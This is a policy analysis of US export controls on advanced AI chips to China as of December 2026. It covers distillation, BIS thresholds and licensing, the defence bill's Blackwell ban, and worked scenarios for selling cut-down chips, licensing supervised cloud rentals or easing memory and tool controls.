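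One route is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. CNAS (2026) explains that American data centres generate those answers, which frees Chinese developers' own chips for other uses. Once one Chinese developer has trained a model this way, others can distil from it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

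Anthropic agrees, and argues that Chinese labs have the talent to keep up but not the computing power. It says they have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Anthropic competes with these labs and would benefit from tighter controls, so its account warrants some caution. But the argument about distillation is plausible, because generating good training data takes a lot of computing power.

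Distillation makes the effect of the export controls hard to isolate. Chinese developers might have caught up completely with both distillation and plenty of chips, so a small gap does not prove that the controls failed. Ahmed lists the controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs, and if the gap widens in 2027, either or both could be the cause.

Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. With less revenue, they would probably buy fewer chips than their American rivals even if they could buy freely. However, the shortage may itself reduce their revenue, because a company without spare chips cannot take on more customers. Beijing's import limits also account for some of the shortage.

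Until November 2026 the controls restricted buying chips much more than using them. The progress of Chinese models so far is therefore weak evidence of how they would progress if companies could neither buy nor rent chips. The November rule has probably had little effect on the models Chinese companies have released, because operators have until February to get licences for existing rentals and a large training run can take months.

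The controls may limit how widely Chinese companies can offer AI more than they limit how good their best models are. A developer can reserve its scarce chips for one important training run, as DeepSeek did for V3, but serving more users takes more chips. RAND similarly argued in 2025 that total computing capacity would matter more than which country had the better model at a given moment. China is far behind on that measure, even at its large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

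## Which rules would have to change for more computing power to reach China

China could receive more H200s without any change in American rules, because the Chinese government is holding back chips that the US has already approved. Most other barriers are American, and US officials could lower nearly all of them with a licensing decision or a new regulation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips may soon be an exception, because the annual defence bill would ban their sale to China for at least 18 months.

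The table takes each barrier separately and assumes that the others stay as they were in early December 2026. The times are rough estimates.

| Barrier | Change that would open it | Who can make it | How fast | What would still block the flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip thresholds in 3A090 | Raise the TPP and density limits | BIS, by rule | Weeks to months | Entity List, Beijing's import limits |
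| Review policy for sales to China | Raise the January 2026 limits and the volume cap, or approve a sale despite the presumption of denial | BIS, by rule or licensing decision | Weeks to months for a rule, up to about 90 days for a licence | Beijing's import limits, short supply |
| Headquarters test | Review sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad case by case, or drop the test | BIS, by rule | Weeks to months | Cloud threshold, five-country requirement |
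| Cloud threshold | Raise it, or approve large rentals | BIS, by rule or licensing decision | Weeks to months for a rule, up to about 90 days for a licence | Nvidia's own limits on its cloud partners |
| Five-country requirement | Take a country off the list, or approve shipments to it | BIS, by rule or licensing decision | Weeks to months for a rule, up to about 90 days for a licence | Headquarters test, cloud threshold |
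| Foundry presumption | Let Chinese designers use transistor counts again | BIS, by rule | Weeks to months, then months of production | Entity List, TSMC's own checks |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Raise the density limit in 3A090.c | BIS, by rule | Weeks to months | Entity List, short supply |
| American chipmaking tools | Narrow the tool and end-use controls | BIS, by rule | Weeks to months, then a year or more to raise output | Entity List, lack of Dutch and Japanese machines |
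| Dutch and Japanese tools | Grant more licences | The Netherlands and Japan | Months, then a year or more to raise output | American rules on US persons and foreign-made tools |
| China's import limits | Approve more purchases | Beijing | Days | American licence conditions and volume cap |

The president can direct BIS to make any of the changes in its rows. Congress could make them too, by passing a law.

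Changing the chip thresholds would have the widest effect, because the headquarters test, the cloud threshold and the five-country requirement all depend on the same classification codes. If BIS took the H200 out of 3A090, an unlisted Chinese company doing ordinary commercial work could buy H200s in Shanghai, order them through a Singapore subsidiary or rent any number of them in Osaka without a licence. If BIS did this by raising the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 16,000, it would also have to raise the performance density limit, because the H200's performance density of 19.4 separately puts it under 3A090.a.

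Relaxing the headquarters test alone would have less effect, because another control could still limit purchases. If BIS let Chinese companies buy B200s for their own data centres in Osaka, the November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies would, read literally, cover those data centres too. A Chinese company's subsidiary could install 333 B200s without a licence but would need one to add more.

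Adding a country to the list of diversion risks is easier than removing one. The commerce secretary can add a country after consulting one other senior official, but BIS describes no similar shortcut for removing one. Singapore's quickest route to more chips is therefore to reach an understanding with Washington about how BIS will treat licence applications.

### How firmly the rules are fixed

BIS can loosen the chip controls under the same powers it used to tighten them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch broad power to list items, require licences and set the terms for granting them. Congress did not set any of the performance thresholds, including those for TPP, and the Act does not require BIS to refuse China a particular chip.

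BIS can also change its rules without warning. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and wait before the final rule takes effect, but the 2018 Act exempts BIS from these steps. BIS used the exemption in January 2026, when its new review policy took effect the day it was published. The Act also rules out most lawsuits over how BIS makes its rules, so opponents of a looser policy would have little chance of stopping it in court.

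BIS issued the chip rules of October 2023, December 2024 and November 2026 as "interim final rules". These rules take effect before BIS considers comments, have no expiry date, and can remain interim for years. BIS issued the January 2026 licensing rule as a "final rule" without asking for comments, but can amend it just as easily.

Controls can be suspended quickly. About six weeks after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year, again by final rule.

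A licensing decision is faster still and less visible. The present rules set a presumption of denial but allow BIS to license a sale of B200s to Beijing. US law keeps most licence applications confidential, so the public might learn of the sale only from Nvidia's accounts or the press.

### Bills that would bind the executive

Congress is trying to take some of these choices away from BIS. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which retells Bloomberg's reporting, describes the AI Overwatch Act as the defence bill's central export measure. The act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would ban Blackwell-class chips for China and other countries of concern and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also includes language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres, backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

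The ban would restrict BIS more than the 30-day window would. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can sign or veto. A president who wanted the sale would veto the measure, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. The window would still require BIS to tell Congress about sales before they happened, which might deter some of them.

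| Bill | What it would do | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review other licences | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks or similar measures for exported chips | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools, including Dutch and Japanese ones | In the defence bill |
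| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control remote access directly | Passed by the House in January, with no Senate vote |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones | Dropped from the previous year's defence bill |

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that the three measures in the bill were already part of the House's plans in July, and that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill while the Senate's version had cleared only committee. On 3 December, Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. The negotiated text followed on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI, citing Bloomberg, reports that Congress is on track to pass it within days.

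President Trump could still veto the bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century and overrode his veto of one in January 2021. If the bill becomes law before the end of December, the Blackwell ban will last until at least June 2028 unless Congress repeals it.

Nvidia's position has also changed. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his legislation, "and now you're saying you're for it?" BIS had already included a similar condition in its January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that a sale to China will not delay American orders. BIS can remove that condition at any time, whereas only Congress could have repealed the GAIN AI Act.

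The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to extend export controls to remote access, but would not require it to. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that BIS could do so if use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then regulate a Chinese company's login to a data centre in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover.

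The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site. The advocacy group FDD Action was still arguing for the bill in June, in its endorsement *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A 2024 version also passed the House but stalled in the Senate.

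### Selling a cut-down Blackwell chip

Suppose the administration wants to let Nvidia sell China a B200 with 30% of its arithmetic units switched off and its memory unchanged. The chip's TPP would be:

36,000 × 0.7 = 25,200

The chip's memory bandwidth would stay at about 8,000 gigabytes per second. The chip would exceed both January limits, 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS could raise them to, say, 26,000 and 8,500. To do so, it would have to change the numbers in the review policy in section 742.6 of the EAR and in the list of certifications in part 748. The matching policy in section 744.23 refers back to section 742.6, so the new limits would apply there automatically.

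Nvidia still could not sell the chip to China, because the volume cap limits those sales to 50% of US sales and the chip has no American customers. If Nvidia persuaded American companies to buy 100,000 of them, it could send 50,000 to China, with the same combined TPP as about 80,000 H200s. That is roughly how much Nvidia sold to China under license in its latest quarter.

BIS would therefore have to change the cap too, perhaps by counting American purchases of all Blackwell chips. If American customers had received a million full B200s (an invented figure), the cap would be 18 billion aggregate TPP:

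18,000,000,000 ÷ 25,200 = 714,285 chips

This would equal more than 1.1 million H200s. The package's effect on China's computing power thus depends much more on the cap than on the two performance limits. A B200 cut in half would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000. It is already within both limits, so only the cap and the other conditions would restrict its export to China.

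Two of those conditions would be awkward. Nvidia would have to certify that the sale does not delay American orders, although it reported supply constraints for Blackwell systems in the summer. It would also have to bring the chips to the United States for testing, and the president might need to amend his tariff proclamation if he wanted the 25% duty to cover the new product. Sales to mainland buyers would not require a change to the headquarters test, but without one a Chinese company could not expect to use the chips at a subsidiary in Malaysia.

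Until the defence bill becomes law, BIS can complete this package alone. After that, Nvidia would have to check whether the chip's performance exceeds the law's limit. Even a chip within the limit could face the 30-day review in Congress. Beijing would then decide how many of the chips could enter China.

### Licensing monitored cloud access

The administration could instead keep the best chips out of China and let Chinese companies rent them under supervision. If an operator in Osaka wanted to rent 10,000 B200s to a Chinese AI company, the rental would come to 360 million aggregate TPP, 30 times the threshold. BIS already reviews applications for such rentals case by case, so it could approve this one without changing the rules.

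BIS could attach conditions to the licence, such as requiring the operator to name the customer, keep usage logs, admit inspectors and cut off service on request. Some of the monitoring technology already exists. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The software helps BIS establish where the chips are, but BIS needs the operator's logs to know who is using them.

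The headquarters test, which carries a presumption of denial, is the provision most likely to obstruct monitored rentals, because BIS could apply it to chips that an operator buys for a single Chinese tenant. BIS would need to state that a monitored rental falls only under the rental control, or operators would hesitate to order the chips.

Nvidia's quota for its cloud partners also affects how many chips a licence would have to cover. If at least 51% of an operator's chips must serve non-Chinese customers, an operator renting 10,000 chips to a Chinese company would need about 20,400 in total, and the licence would have to cover all of them.

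BIS could struggle with the number of applications. The Center for Technology and Statecraft's figures imply that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 400,000 top Blackwell chips outside the United States, or 24 billion aggregate TPP. To keep all of them running, BIS would have to approve about 67 Osaka-sized licences. The exemption for recommender systems would lower that number, but many contracts are smaller, which would raise it. BIS would have to decide most of the applications before 17 February 2027 or extend the deadline.

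BIS would also have to approve the destination for shipments to a Malaysian-owned operator. An American-owned site in Malaysia would need only the rental licence, so this package would probably send more business to American cloud companies. The remote-access language in the AI Overwatch Act could limit BIS's discretion, so operators should wait for the enacted text before signing long contracts.

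This is the only one of the three packages in which Chinese customs officers have no role, because the chips never enter China. Beijing could still tell its companies not to depend on foreign data centres, but it has tolerated that dependence for years.

### Easing the controls on memory and tools

A third way to give China more computing power is to help it make chips. Allowing exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China would have the quickest effect, because Chinese factories seem able to produce more processor dies than they have memory for.

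BIS could raise the limit in 3A090.c from 2 to 5 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This would free HBM2E, at about 4.2, while newer generations would stay controlled. If Chinese companies then imported 4 million stacks, at eight per processor, they could complete 500,000 chips like Huawei's Ascend 910C:

500,000 × 12,500 = 6.25 billion aggregate TPP

That equals about 395,000 H200s before packaging losses. CXMT's expected memory output for 2026 would be enough for half that many processors.

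But Huawei is on the Entity List, and the direct product rule that stops TSMC from making Huawei's chips without a licence should also cover Korean memory made with American tools. Several other Chinese AI chip designers, including Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads, are also on the list. Unless BIS also licensed sales to these companies, the change would mainly help unlisted designers such as Alibaba. Samsung and SK Hynix would also need to have memory available to sell, and Nvidia and AMD want that memory for their own products.

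Relaxing controls on chipmaking tools would take longer to increase China's computing power and would involve more governments. To help SMIC make more advanced chips, BIS would have to loosen its controls on the machines and on what factories use them for, approve sales to SMIC despite its place on the Entity List, and let US persons service the equipment. The Netherlands would have to license the export of more ASML scanners. SMIC would then need a year or more to install the machines and raise its yield. If memory were still scarce, many of the extra dies would sit in storage.

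Allowing exports of more tools to Chinese memory factories would have a similar effect to the HBM change, but more slowly, since CXMT could eventually make the stacks itself. It would also be harder to reverse, because CXMT would keep making HBM once it knew how, whereas BIS could later stop shipments of memory.

The MATCH Act would instead tighten controls, giving allies 150 days to align theirs with the American ones. Negotiators softened its servicing provision from an outright ban to a licence requirement, so BIS could still let ASML service restricted tools in China. The Dutch government has a reason to ask for these licences, because ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

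### What trade talks can change

China has already won one change to the export controls by bargaining. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Beijing responded to this and to US tariffs with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, and both governments then suspended their measures. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

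The suspension of the Affiliates Rule now runs until 10 January 2027. Extending it again would do little to loosen the controls on AI chips, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Beijing would also gain little from more H200 licences while it is holding back the chips that Washington has approved. Easing the controls on HBM would be a better offer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked the United States to do this as part of a trade deal.

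Tan argues that Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad makes Beijing less dependent on buying American ones, so restricting rentals would make chip licences more valuable in a negotiation. The November rule has given the United States leverage in such a negotiation, because BIS can now offer to approve large rentals, or threaten to refuse them, without changing the regulation.

If the defence bill makes a Blackwell ban law, the president will not be able to offer China those chips in return for rare earths unless the law allows it. Negotiators sometimes benefit from such limits, since the other side cannot demand what they have no power to give. But Beijing can still retaliate against the United States for what Congress does. It denounced the three measures in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

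### The case for selling

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country. On this view, the United States can stay ahead while selling China older or weaker chips. Nvidia adds that developers who use its chips write software for them and then find it hard to switch, so sales keep Chinese companies dependent on an American supplier.

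The best reply is that Beijing does not intend to stay dependent. Its limits on H200 purchases let Chinese companies fill a gap with Nvidia's products until Huawei closes it. The experience of 2026 supports this reply. Sales may still have some effect on dependence, since Chinese developers still ask for Nvidia chips when they train models, but that dependence has not given Washington much influence over Beijing's policy.

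Huang's second principle also doesn't specify how large the American lead should be. The United States would satisfy it with twice as many chips as China or with ten times as many.

### The case for renting under supervision

Renting computing power to Chinese companies is easier to reverse than selling them chips, because the provider can end the rental. Tan adds that Washington might learn more about Chinese AI by letting these companies use supervised data centres than by keeping them out. Cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor customers' work, but they have the technical ability to do so, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad.

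Tan also warns that if the government cuts off rentals while Chinese AI poses a limited danger, it cannot threaten to cut them off later. This is slightly overstated, because BIS can grant licences and withdraw them again. But each reversal weakens the threat, as Chinese companies learn not to rely on American supply. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and then said in July that it would license the chip, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it.

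Opponents of supervised renting make a strong argument that supervision comes too late if the customer has already copied the trained model. A Chinese company that knows the US government is monitoring it will also keep its most sensitive work in China, so the intelligence gained may be worth less than it seems. The argument that renting allows surveillance applies mainly to American providers, not to a Japanese operator in Osaka.

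There is also dispute over how much rented computing power is dangerous. Tan describes how INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and considers these enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is right for the largest models of 2026, but 2,300 B200s have about 2.6 times the aggregate TPP of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Supervisors who looked only for clusters large enough to train frontier models would miss a good deal of work on other capable models.

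### The case for denying both

Those who want to block both sales and rentals argue that the rules should treat them consistently, because a model trained on rented chips is no less capable than one trained on purchased chips. Huang largely conceded this point to the senators. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. According to Hendrix, Tim Scott said at the hearing that Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand was unacceptable. Elizabeth Warren backs all three measures in the defence bill.

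Denial also protects American AI companies. If Chinese developers can use American chips to match American models, they may take customers from the firms that paid for the original research. Tan notes that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. The November rule restricted only those centres, so a consistent policy of denial would need something like Lawler's bill.

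The strongest objection to denying China computing power is that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, as *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues. The paper recommends that the government combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. Denial also invites retaliation over rare earths, annoys countries that host data centres, and may push some of them towards Chinese suppliers. The last risk is small for now, because Chinese companies have few AI chips to export.

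Supporters of the controls can accept that denying China chips only delays it and still think the delay worthwhile, if the United States uses the time well. The length of the delay depends on China's own chip production. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would hurt Chinese developers most if the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold, since Huawei could not make enough processors to replace the banned chips. If Washington relaxed the HBM controls in a trade deal during those 18 months, it would undo part of the ban's effect.
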